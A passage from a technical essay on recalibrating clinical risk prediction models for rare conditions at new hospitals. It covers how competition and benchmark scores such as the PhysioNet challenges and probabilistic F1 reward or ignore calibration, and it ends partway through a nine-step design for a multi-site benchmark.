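Resetting uses the prevalence formula to add the same amount to every patient's log-odds. The hospital can calculate its event rate from existing records without having run the model. But resetting assumes a prevalence shift, and it miscalibrates a good model if only the case mix differs.

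Intercept-only recalibration also adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, but the amount comes from comparing the number of events observed at the hospital with the number the model predicted for the same patients. If only the case mix differs, the correction is therefore close to zero. This makes intercept-only recalibration the safer choice when the cause is uncertain and the hospital has enough events.

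Recalibrating the intercept and slope, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, replaces each patient's log-odds L with c + b·L. It suits an overfitted model, but the slope is hard to estimate. For the heart valve model, at a prevalence of 1.8%, Riley and colleagues' formula implies that 500 patients would give a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 1.44 around a true slope of 1.

Isotonic regression does not assume a straight line. It sorts the local patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the predicted risk rises. Each group's observed frequency then becomes the new predicted risk for its patients. Ten events can produce at most ten different risks above zero, and patients ranked below the lowest-ranked event all get a risk of exactly 0.

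None of these four methods can reverse the risk ranking of any two patients, so none can repair a model that has missed something about a particular group of patients. Refitting can, but it takes nearly as much data as building a new model. Carriero and colleagues calculated a minimum of 1,797 patients for a model with 8 predictors at 2% prevalence. Even that may not be enough, because such sample size rules are designed to give good performance on average across many possible samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) proposes calculations that also account for how much performance varies between samples.

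### Resetting to local prevalence in practice

ARMD-Predict is a set of models that estimate, before laboratory results are ready, whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built it from 7.5 million pairs of a bacterial culture and an antibiotic at four US academic medical centres. Because resistance varies from place to place, users can enter the local rate, for example from their hospital's annual resistance summary, and the program adjusts the predicted risks accordingly.

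The researchers tested the adjustment by training models on three centres and applying them to the fourth. Of 20 combinations of model and centre, 15 became better calibrated, and the average ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In five of the 20, the resistance rate differed from the rate in training by at least three percentage points. Four of these improved, and the average ECE of the five fell from 0.061 to 0.037. More than half of their average error remained, so differences in prevalence were probably not the only problem.

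These results assume that the hospital knows its resistance rate exactly. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge that they used the actual rate among the test patients, which a hospital could not know in advance. It would have to use last year's rate, which may come from a different mix of patients.

In a second test, they resampled the data to imitate a hospital with 40% resistance, and the adjustment reduced the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. But the resampling changed only the shares of resistant and susceptible infections and kept the distribution of scores within each group the same. The formula assumes exactly this kind of change, so the test can't show how often real hospitals differ in that way.

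### How many events a correction needs

A correction replaces a possible error in the model with chance error from the local sample. Suppose a hospital recalibrates the intercept of a model that is already perfectly calibrated for its patients, using 500 patients at 2% prevalence. About 10 will have the event, so the observed number will often differ from the expected number by chance. According to the formula for the O:E ratio, the hospital could easily multiply every risk by anything from 0.54 to 1.85, so a correct risk of 5% could become 3% or 9%.

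On the log scale, an intercept correction reduces the average squared error only if the model's true error is larger than the standard error of the local O:E ratio. The table gives the corresponding rule of thumb for a prevalence of 2%.

| Local patients | Expected events | The correction helps if risks are wrong by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | about 2 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.37 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1.15 |
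| 5,000 | 100 | 1.10 |

The first row makes the correction look better than it is, because in a sample with no events the correction would drive every risk towards zero. A hospital with few events can also make a partial correction by combining its own O:E ratio with results from other sites. In the earlier invented example with ten events, the hospital would then multiply the risks by 1.19 instead of 1.43.

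### Ebrahim's simulation

A better model might not need correcting. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated data tables. A user supplies a table of past patients, and the network returns risks for new ones without further fitting.

In October 2026, Ebrahim tested three of the newest models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, in a simulation with known true risks. The plan, including the rules for calling one model better than another, was public before the main run. The main comparison was with FLIC, a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights stable when events are few. FLIC also makes the average predicted risk equal the observed frequency in the training data.

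Ebrahim tested 58 scenarios. The 48 main ones covered every combination of four relationships between predictors and risk, prevalences of 3%, 10% and 30%, and training samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. The other ten included complications such as many useless predictors. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its intercept was within 0.1 of 0, its slope was within 0.1 of 1, and its average predicted risk was close to the true value (within 0.3 percentage points at 3% prevalence).

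| Prevalence, 3,000 training patients | Events | Weakly calibrated: FLIC, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 | Weakly calibrated: TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 900 | 75–83% of samples | 29–39% |
| 10% | 300 | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 3% | 90 | 35–50% | 1–3% |

At 3% prevalence, a developer with 3,000 patients had at best an even chance of producing a weakly calibrated model. Sampling variation accounts for much of the miscalibration. With 90 expected events, the observed event rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.3 percentage points in about a third of samples, and no method can detect the error from the sample.

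TabICLv2 did much worse, mainly because a default setting makes its predicted risks more extreme. With 3,000 patients at 3% prevalence, its average predicted risk was about a fifth too low. When Ebrahim changed the setting in the scenarios with 10% prevalence, the share of samples that met the standard for weak calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. A hospital using the model as supplied would have had no obvious reason to change the setting.

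TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to FLIC in average distance from the true risks in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and better in the other 4. Those 4 scenarios all had 200 patients and 3% prevalence, so only about six patients had the event, and FLIC's risks were much too extreme. The criterion for equivalence was loose, since even the true risks counted as only equivalent to FLIC in 12 scenarios. In 1,000 further scenarios with randomly chosen settings, the foundation models were clearly better than FLIC in 25% to 38% and clearly worse in none. Most of the gains came with small samples and many predictors.

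Ebrahim also recalibrated the models on 100 or 500 further patients from the same population. When the training sample had 500 patients, every correction based on 100 patients made calibration worse. In one scenario at 10% prevalence, recalibrating the intercept and slope raised TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error (ICI) from 0.015 to 0.035. Recalibrating on 500 patients helped a lot only where the original model was poor. It made calibration worse when the training sample had 3,000 patients, because there was little error to remove. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both recalibration sample sizes.

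In two tests on real data where the prevalence changed, however, every model was badly miscalibrated, no matter how many patients it had been trained on. In one test, the models were trained on British stroke patients, 80% of whom had died or were dependent on others after six months, and then predicted the same outcome in other countries, where the share was 55%. In the other, the death rate was 4.9% among the training patients and 19% among test patients who met a stricter definition of sepsis.

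| Test on real data | Prevalence in training | Prevalence in testing | ICI before | ICI after recalibration on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or dependency after stroke | 80% | 55% | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Death among sepsis patients | 4.9% | 19% | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |

Recalibrating the intercept and slope on 500 local patients removed most of the error, and using 100 patients removed less. Resetting to local prevalence might also have removed much of the error, though Ebrahim did not test this. The formula predicts an intercept of −1.19 for stroke, where the models' median intercepts were −1.1 to −1.5, and 1.52 for sepsis, where they were 1.2 to 1.5.

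Ebrahim recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the training sample was small or the population differs. That number is misleading for a rare condition because 500 patients at 2% prevalence would include about 10 events, compared with about 275 among the 500 stroke patients and about 95 among the 500 sepsis patients. A hospital would need about 4,750 patients at that prevalence to match the number of events in the sepsis test.

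A hospital also cannot rely on a statistical test to show whether the correction has worked. Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrated a model if one test found miscalibration, then raised a warning if a second test still found it. The warnings were right 86% to 88% of the time, but when the rule recalibrated a model and gave no warning, the model was adequately calibrated only about half the time.

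### Whether to find the cause first

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model before asking why its risks are wrong. They point to the Framingham model of heart disease risk, which researchers have recalibrated for several ethnic groups and countries. Changing the intercept for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding race as a predictor, yet some of these researchers did not discuss why the model was wrong for that group.

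They argue mainly from a hypothetical case. Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B's method of assessment is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original in most other places. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original will soon be better even at Hospital B.

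Swaminathan and colleagues also argue that knowing why a model is miscalibrated helps other hospitals. In models of prostate biopsy results, a family history of cancer was a stronger predictor in ordinary practice than in research. Research staff recorded every affected relative, while clinicians tended to note only striking cases. Any hospital can check how its own staff record family history without first collecting outcomes. By contrast, validating a sepsis model separately at every US hospital with an intensive care unit would be impractical, since there are about 5,000, many with fewer than five beds.

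Others treat local updating as a normal part of using a model. In a 2019 paper on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers to consider updating any model they find poorly calibrated. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends that radiology departments validate broadly trained models on their own patients, adjust thresholds or calibration where necessary, and keep monitoring the models. The practical argument for updating is that investigating the cause of miscalibration takes time and expertise, may not find it, and leaves clinicians using wrong risks in the meantime.

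Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked for the cause of the miscalibration, and they think even a partial explanation is useful. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody can find a cause. The history of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, supports routine updating in that situation. A single correction in 2001 would have left its predicted risks at about double the correct level by 2011, whatever the reason for the drift.

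When a condition is rare, looking for the cause of miscalibration before correcting it is often also faster. A hospital that sees 5,000 patients a year at 2% prevalence needs a year to observe 100 events, but it can immediately compare predictors across thousands of patients without the event. It should at least rule out missed events and effective treatment before lowering any risks. If neither explains the error, and the error is clearly larger than chance would produce, an intercept correction with a fixed review date is better than leaving the risks wrong.

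## What current benchmarks and reporting rules measure

A benchmark is a shared dataset and score that lets different teams compare their models. Teams work to improve the score, so errors that don't affect it tend to go uncorrected. For a rare condition and a new site, a reader of a benchmark needs to know five things:

- the prevalence in the test data, and whether it is natural
- the score that ranks the entries
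- whether calibration affects the result
- whether the test includes whole sites that supplied no training data
- whether the organizers publish results for each site

The PhysioNet Challenges are annual competitions in which teams submit programs and the organizers run them on hidden patient data. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a challenge on predicting sepsis in intensive care, and *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes one on detecting this parasitic infection from heart tracings.

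Two papers test models moved from one health record system to another. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) moved a model from Taiwanese insurance records to US hospital records. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) moved one from a children's hospital in Toronto to MIMIC, a Boston hospital database.

| Test | Prevalence | Main score | Calibration scored? | Whole sites held out? | Results per site? |
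|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2019, sepsis | 8.8% and 5.7% at the two public hospital systems, natural after exclusions | Usefulness of hourly alarms | No | One of three | Yes |
| PhysioNet 2025, Chagas disease | About 2%, natural in one hidden source and artificially restored in two | Share of cases in the top 5% of predicted risks | No | All three hidden sources | Yes |
| Zhang, Taiwan to Boston | As recorded, varies by outcome | AUPRC, then AUROC and F1 | No | No, the model also trains on Boston patients | One target site |
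| Guo and colleagues, Toronto to Boston | As recorded, varies by outcome | AUROC | Not in the headline results | For pretraining | One target site |

### Sepsis at a hidden hospital

The 2019 challenge used records from three US hospital systems. The organizers published data on 40,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (A) and Emory in Atlanta (B). They withheld data on another 22,761 patients, including everyone from a third, unnamed system (C).

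Each program either raised or withheld an alarm for every hour of a patient's stay. An alarm earned points if it came between 12 hours before and 3 hours after sepsis began, with the most points at 6 hours before. A program lost a few points for a false alarm and many more for raising no alarm close to the onset of sepsis. The organizers then rescaled the total so that a perfect program scored 1 and a program that never raised an alarm scored 0. A negative score therefore means the hospital would have been better off without the alarms.

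These points, like a decision threshold, set how many false alarms are acceptable for each detected case. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to reflect clinical practice in general and note that a hospital could substitute its own.

The table gives the five highest-ranked entries, followed by two that ranked much lower.

| Entry | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (hidden) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
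| 1st place | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2nd place | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3rd place | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| 4th place | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| 5th place | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| CIS2216 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| ARUL | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.182 | 0.131 |

All five leading programs did more harm than good at Hospital C. The final score hardly reflects this because it pools the points from all patients. Judging from the published scores, Hospital C carried only about 13% of the weight. If each hospital system had counted equally, the second-placed team would have beaten the winner, 0.254 to 0.248.

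CIS2216 and ARUL did better at Hospital C, the hidden hospital, than at Hospitals A and B, which supplied the training data. In *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, Reyna and Clifford (2020) acknowledge that some weaker programs transferred to Hospital C, but consider them inadequate in general. That is a fair judgement of the programs' scores at A and B, but a hospital like C would have done better with either CIS2216 or ARUL than with the winner.

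The organizers also compared the entries' rankings across hospitals. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means the entries come in the same order at both hospitals, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Hospitals compared | Entries ranked by AUROC | Entries ranked by alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Someone who looked only at AUROC would conclude that results at Hospital A are an excellent guide to the best program for Hospital C. By the alarm score, they are no guide at all. (The correlations concern the order of the entries, so they don't show that the AUROCs themselves were as high at C as elsewhere.)

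A likely explanation is that the programs still ranked patients in a sensible order at Hospital C but raised alarms at the wrong level of risk. To illustrate the effect with the invented population, suppose clinicians use a decision threshold of 20%, and a model at its original hospital selects the same patients as Rule 2, with a net benefit of 0.0036. At a new hospital, a laboratory difference raises every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the model selects the same patients as Rule 1. The AUROC is unchanged, but the net benefit falls to −0.0105, which is worse than acting on nobody.

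An experiment by Reyna and Clifford fits this explanation. They combined the predictions of many entries by voting. At Hospitals A and B, a simple majority raised an alarm, but at Hospital C, all but one of the selected programs had to agree. The combined program did modestly better than the individual ones at all three hospitals. However, Reyna and colleagues published no O:E ratios or calibration curves for the entries, so we can't tell how much recalibration would have reduced the failure.

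Voting could not help much more because the programs made the same mistakes. Their alarms were especially similar at Hospital C, even though the teams worked separately and used methods ranging from simple regression to deep learning. If a hospital runs several models trained on the same data, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

Reyna and Clifford also warn that Hospital C may have differed too much for any program to succeed without local data. They had checked that individual measurements were comparable, but combinations of measurements or clinical practice could still have differed. The challenge gives strong evidence that good results at two hospitals can fail to carry over to a third, but it can't show how often this happens because it hid only one hospital.

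### Chagas disease and the top 5%

Chagas disease is an infection, spread mainly by insects, that can damage the heart years later. A blood test can confirm it, but the parts of Latin America where it is common cannot test everyone. The 2025 challenge asked teams to use electrocardiograms (ECGs) to choose whom to test first.

The score is the share of all patients with the disease who are among the 5% with the highest predicted risks. The 5% cutoff roughly matches the region's capacity for blood tests. Choosing patients at random would give a score of 0.05, and at 2% prevalence a perfect model would score 1. Because capacity is fixed, this score suits the decision much better than accuracy or F1.

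The organizers tested the programs on three hidden sources of Brazilian patients and averaged the three scores, so each source had equal weight.

| Entry | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio (1st) | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| DlaskaLabMUI (2nd) | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| AIChagas (3rd) | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 | 0.280 |
| Median of all teams | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 | |

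Scores were far lower in ELSA-Brasil. The winning program found nearly half of the cases in REDS-II but only an eighth in ELSA-Brasil. Of the patients it selected, about 19% had the disease in REDS-II and about 5% in ELSA-Brasil, where 2% of all patients had it.

Reyna and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to case mix. REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 included many patients whose hearts the disease had already damaged, and this damage shows on an ECG, whereas most people in ELSA-Brasil had no symptoms. Prevalence can't explain the difference because it was about the same in all three test sets.

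The leading three teams finish in a different order in ELSA-Brasil, with AIChagas first, but the test set has too few cases for this order to mean much. At 2.04% prevalence, the 13,739 recordings include about 280 cases, of which the three programs found roughly 36, 35 and 33. The 95% interval for a score of 0.125 runs from about 0.09 to 0.16.

Only ELSA-Brasil had a natural prevalence of about 2%. The other two sources originally had similar numbers of patients with and without the disease, so the organizers added copies of the negative recordings until the prevalence matched. They altered the copies with noise, filters and different sampling rates to imitate other devices.

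Copying negative recordings makes the score easier to compare between sources, but it adds hardly any information about people without the disease. REDS-II has 1,979 original recordings from 631 patients. If half of the recordings are negative, reaching 2% prevalence takes about 48 versions of each negative one. Treating these versions as separate patients could make the interval for specificity up to seven times too narrow.

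A program could separate many of the published training cases by recognizing their source, as the pneumonia networks recognized the hospital. One source, SaMi-Trop, contains only patients with Chagas disease, while another, PTB-XL, contains European patients whom the organizers assumed not to have it, and the two use different sampling rates. Recognizing the source does not help in the final test, because each hidden source contains both kinds of patient and the organizers score it separately.

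The challenge does not reward correct predicted risks, however. The labels in the largest training source came from patients' reports, whereas the hidden labels came from blood tests. A program could therefore learn the wrong average risk without lowering its score. Teams could also balance their training data. *Reliability-Aware Hierarchical Learning for Chagas Detection from Electrocardiogram under Expert Label Scarcity* (Wen and Kang) describes an entry that upsampled the rare positive cases. That made sense under the rules, but a clinic would have to recalibrate the output before using it to tell patients their risks.

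The score finds the top 5% of predicted risks after all the patients have arrived, using a new cut-off for each source. A clinic that sees patients one at a time must instead set its cut-off in advance. If predicted risks are higher among its patients than among those used to choose the cut-off, it will run out of tests too early.

### What other competition scores reward

The mammography challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ranked entries by probabilistic F1. This score appears to suit predicted risks because it uses them directly, without a threshold. With p as a patient's predicted risk and y as the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), it is

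probabilistic F1 = 2 × sum of (p × y) / (sum of p + sum of y)

As with ordinary F1, raising a patient's predicted risk improves the score, on average, only if the patient's true risk is more than half the current score. If it is, the team does best by raising the prediction to 1, and otherwise by lowering it to 0, so the best possible submission contains no probabilities between 0 and 1.

The invented population shows how large the reward for this can be. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives patients one of three risks:

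| Patients (invented numbers) | Number | Events | Correct risk | Risk that improves the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both rules | 1,580 | 600 | 38% | 100% |
| Selected by Rule 1 only | 9,620 | 800 | 8.3% | 0 |
| Selected by neither | 88,800 | 600 | 0.7% | 0 |

The correct risks have a probabilistic F1 of 0.15. Replacing them with the values in the last column raises the score to 0.335, which is the ordinary F1 of Rule 2. A team that submitted well-calibrated risks would therefore rank below a team that submitted those values instead.

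The ISIC 2024 skin cancer challenge used a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where sensitivity is at least 80%. Like the full AUROC, this score depends only on how a model ranks cases, but it rewards ranking the least obvious cancers above harmless spots. The cutoff is reasonable for a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up examination. In the invented example, however, Rule 1 has a sensitivity of 70% and Rule 2 has 30%, so the score would exclude both of the points the clinicians are choosing between.

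| Score | What a team gains most from |
|---|---|
| Alarm score, PhysioNet 2019 | Alarms shortly before sepsis begins, with few at other times |
| Cases in the top 5%, PhysioNet 2025 | Moving cases across the 5% line, wherever they end up above it |
| Probabilistic F1, RSNA | Replacing predicted risks with 0 or 1 |
| Partial AUROC, ISIC 2024 | Better ranking of the cases that are hardest to find |
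| AUPRC | Better ranking among the patients with the highest predicted risks |
| AUROC | Better ranking of any patient with the event against any without it |

Only the 2019 alarm score and probabilistic F1 can fall because a program's predicted risks are too high or too low at a new hospital. The alarm score measures these errors only through their effect on alarms, and probabilistic F1 can also rise when the predicted risks become less accurate.

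### Moving models between health record systems

Many recent models for health records are foundation models, which researchers pretrain on many patient histories. Hospitals and countries use different codes for the same diagnosis or drug, so much of the research is about making a model work on records from other hospitals or countries.

Zhang pretrained models on the insurance records of nearly 4 million people in Taiwan, then adapted them to MIMIC-IV. For comparison, Zhang trained one model from scratch on Boston patients and pretrained another on Boston patients only.

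| AUPRC in Boston | From scratch | Pretrained in Taiwan | Pretrained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |

Pretraining in Taiwan gave 73% of the gain from pretraining in Boston for predicting deaths, and 65% for predicting long stays. This is useful evidence for a hospital with few records of its own. But all three models also trained on 80% of the Boston patients before the test, so the experiment shows how well a model can be adapted to a new site, but not how well it would perform there without local training.

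Zhang chose AUPRC as the main score because several of the outcomes are rare, and added AUROC and F1. None of these measures whether the adapted model predicts the right number of deaths. F1 is hard to interpret without the prevalence. The Taiwanese model's F1 for readmission was 0.47, with an AUROC of only 0.63. If 30% of patients were readmitted, a rule that flagged everyone would have an F1 of 0.46.

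Zhang also used EHRSHOT, a benchmark of US health records that tests how well models adapt from a few labelled patients. In the 16-example setting, the Taiwanese models had a higher AUPRC than the best published result on all five disease predictions. Learning from so few patients is useful for rare diseases, but it makes calibration harder. At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 16 patients would include no events 72% of the time. A benchmark can avoid this by selecting patients both with and without the event, but then the prevalence in the training examples doesn't match that of any hospital.

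Guo and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar codes more directly. Their model, PORTER, uses a written description of each event in a patient's record instead of looking up a code in a fixed list. When they moved PORTER and a similar fixed-list model from Toronto to MIMIC, the fixed-list model dropped 69% of events because its list had no entry for them. PORTER had the higher AUROC on 31 of 36 predictions.

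The move from sick children to adults was demanding. It also changed the definitions of some outcomes, because the researchers defined abnormal laboratory results by each hospital's own reference ranges. Using local ranges may be right for clinical use, but the different definitions could account for part of any change in performance.

In another test, Guo and colleagues used the same Toronto patients and changed only the wording of the events. PORTER kept 97.1% of the average AUROC of a model trained on the new wording. This percentage understates the loss because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the comparison model had an AUROC of 0.85, PORTER's would be about 0.825, a loss of about 7% of the comparison model's improvement over guessing. As with Zhang's results, a hospital would still have to check the predicted risks themselves before using a threshold.

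*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares many kinds of model on 12 smaller datasets and two large intensive care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, with particular attention to rare outcomes. Some of these models predict by looking up similar past patients, but when an event is rare, very few of those patients had it. The paper's proposed method, AWARE, learns which patients to treat as similar and balances the sampling so that patients with the event appear more often.

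AWARE improved AUPRC by up to 12.2% in a test with extremely rare outcomes. On eICU, it raised the simplest look-up model's AUPRC by about 140% and its AUROC by 24%. A model can still be weak after a large relative gain in AUPRC. At 2% prevalence, random guessing has an AUPRC of 0.02, and a 140% gain would raise that to only 0.048.

Balanced sampling could also raise predicted risks, as it does in ordinary training, unless a later step corrects them. The paper ranks models by AUROC and AUPRC, neither of which would show this increase. Its main ranking averages each model's position over the tasks in both databases, so a model can rank first by winning narrowly on many tasks even if it does badly at one site. To see how a model does at each site, a hospital would need to check the separate results in the supplement.

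These papers follow the usual practice in the field. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) writes that standard health-record benchmarks, including EHRSHOT, mainly measure discrimination on a fixed set of tasks. Zheng expects the next generation of benchmarks to also require measuring whether the model can find a large enough group of similar past patients for each new patient, and how well calibrated it is within those groups, because pooling patients can hide errors.

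This would be an improvement, since site can be one of the characteristics that define a group. For rare conditions, though, the groups would have to be large, because at 2% prevalence only two events are expected among 100 similar patients. Zheng also argues for a kind of model that reports such groups to doctors, so the prediction about future benchmarks is partly a hope.

Zheng notes that language models do very well on questions in the style of medical examinations, yet can state false medical information with confidence. An examination score counts correct answers and involves no predicted risk for a patient, so a high score is no evidence that about 5% of the patients to whom a language model assigns a 5% risk will have the outcome.

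### What the reporting rules ask for

Two checklists set the main standards for published studies. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* has 27 main items listing what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging whether a model was built well and whether its reported performance is likely to be biased.

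| Subject | TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report | PROBAST+AI asks assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Which performance measures they used and why, with calibration as an example | Whether the evaluation was appropriate, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples |
| Few events | How they chose the sample size, and the number of events in each analysis | Whether the sample size was reasonable |
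| Balanced training data | Why and how they balanced the data, and any later recalibration | Whether developers recalibrated, and whether they tested the model on data without such balancing |
| Differences between sites | Whether and how they measured them, and the results if they did | No separate question |
| Differences between training and test data | Differences in setting, patients, outcome and predictors | Whether the data suit the intended use |

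The questions on balancing are a clear advance. A developer who discards most of the patients without the event and then reports the model's performance on equally balanced test data would now fail both questions. The requirement to justify the sample size also matters for rare conditions, because it reveals when a test set has thousands of patients but only a handful of events.

Both checklists are weaker on calibration and sites. The TRIPOD+AI item on performance measures lists calibration as one of several examples. A paper that reports only an AUROC, with a confidence interval and a reason for the choice, satisfies the literal wording of the item. This is partly because TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting an analysis and leaves the choice of analysis to researchers.

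The TRIPOD+AI item on results for different hospitals begins "If examined", so a study of ten hospitals can give only pooled results and still comply. Under an earlier item, researchers should report "if and how" they dealt with differences between hospitals, so those who did not look should at least say so. TRIPOD+AI refers readers to a separate checklist, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), for data from several centres, places or studies.

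PROBAST+AI is stricter because assessors judge the quality of the work, but answering "no" to a question does not automatically give a study a poor rating. Moons and colleagues also allow assessors to rate the risk of bias as low without any external test if the developers used a large dataset, validated the model internally and had no serious problems elsewhere. Such a study may estimate performance well for patients from the same sources, but it provides little evidence about another hospital, and a reader who sees only "low risk of bias" could miss that. Assessors rate applicability separately, by judging whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

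The team that won the 2019 challenge could have published only its pooled score of 0.360, with a confidence interval, and still met TRIPOD+AI's requirements on performance, provided it explained its choice of measure and stated that it had not compared hospitals. An assessor using PROBAST+AI could have objected that nobody had measured calibration. Neither checklist would have required the team to report its score of −0.123 at the hidden hospital.

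Researchers have to follow the checklists only where someone enforces them. Moons and colleagues suggested that journals and funders require PROBAST+AI, and that regulators use it to review prediction software that companies submit as a medical device. They described the use of prediction models in 2025 as "largely unregulated and non-standardised". A hospital therefore can't assume that anyone has checked a model's calibration, at its own site or elsewhere, before the model goes on sale.

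## Building a benchmark for rare conditions and many sites

The benchmark specified here has nine steps, and each involves a trade-off. The running example is the invented condition with a prevalence of 2%, for which clinicians act at a predicted risk of 5% or more.

### 1. State the decision, the moment and the thresholds

The organizers write down who will act on the predicted risk, what that person will do, when they will see the prediction and which risk thresholds they might use. For example, an emergency doctor decides within an hour of a patient's arrival whether to order a scan, using a threshold between 3% and 10%. Riley and colleagues advise choosing the threshold, or a range of thresholds, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups.

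Organizers must withhold from the programs everything recorded after the moment of prediction, and they should look closely at earlier entries that show a doctor already suspects the condition. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends examining how the inputs and outcomes came about, and comparing the time of each prediction with the time clinicians recognised the problem, a comparison that exposed the weakness of the Epic sepsis model.

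The drawback is that the result is narrow. A ward that uses the same model a day later needs another test, and so does a clinic that adjusts its care gradually as the risk rises. For gradual decisions, *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends net benefit from a single threshold to a continuum of decisions.

### 2. Keep the natural prevalence

The simplest test set is every eligible patient over a fixed period. If that is too many to process, the organizers can keep all the events and a random sample of the other patients, then weight the results. With a prevalence of π₀ in the sample and π in the clinic, Flores and colleagues give these weights:

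patient with the event: π/π₀

patient without the event: (1 − π)/(1 − π₀)

Suppose the organizers keep 500 events and 500 of the 24,500 other patients. Each event gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each other patient gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Rule 1 selects 350 of the events and 50 of the others. After weighting, these count as 14 true positives and 98 false positives per 1,000 patients. The net benefit is 0.014 − 0.098/19 = 0.0088, the same as in the full population.

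Sampling makes estimates less precise. The 95% interval for the share of event-free patients whom Rule 1 selects runs from 7.4% to 12.6%, compared with 9.6% to 10.4% if the organizers kept everyone. The weights also assume that the sampled patients come from the same clinic as the patients with events, so healthy volunteers cannot replace them.

### 3. Hold out whole sites

The hidden sites should differ in prevalence, region and record system, and these features should appear in different combinations. If the only low-prevalence site is also the only one with a particular record system, nobody can tell whether the prevalence or the record system caused a failure. Two levels of prevalence, two regions and two record systems make eight combinations, so a full design needs eight sites whose data no developer can train on.

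Testing models on held-out patients from the training sites is also worthwhile. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid et al., 2025) describes a competition that tested 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. The models did well at most institutions but noticeably worse at some. The top-ranked model failed on individual patients both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones. If the organizers had tested only at new institutions, they might have blamed every failure on the change of site.

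### 4. Fix the number of events per site

To have at least 100 events, each site needs 5,000 patients at a prevalence of 2% and 20,000 at 0.5%. Across eight sites, the totals are 40,000 and 160,000 patients.

With fewer events, a good model is more likely to fail by chance. If the organizers accept an O:E ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, a perfectly calibrated model would fall outside this range at about 2% of sites with 100 events each, but at about 26% of sites with 25 events each.

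The minimum excludes small hospitals, which may differ most from the hospitals where developers work. To include them, the organizers can extend the test period, though practice may change in the meantime. They can also combine similar sites, as Barreñada and colleagues did when they merged three small Italian centres and two small British ones in their ovarian tumour data. Or they can publish the results of small sites without counting them in the ranking.

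### 5. Require probabilities and use a proper score

Every entry must return a probability for every patient. The organizers rank entries by net benefit over the stated thresholds or by a strictly proper score such as log loss. If they use log loss, they should set a minimum predicted risk, such as 0.01%, because a single prediction of zero for a patient who has the condition would make the score infinite. They also publish the O:E ratio, calibration slope and AUROC for each site.

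Organizers who evaluate models over a range of thresholds must also choose how much weight to give each threshold, because a leaderboard ranks models by a single number. Flores and colleagues note that the developers of decision curves have avoided measuring the area under the curve, which leaves no overall ranking when two models' curves cross. A benchmark has to rank those models, so its organizers must publish the weights they chose. The bounded Brier score weights the thresholds equally. Someone whose clinic uses only the lowest thresholds may reasonably prefer a different model.

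### 6. Decide how to combine the sites

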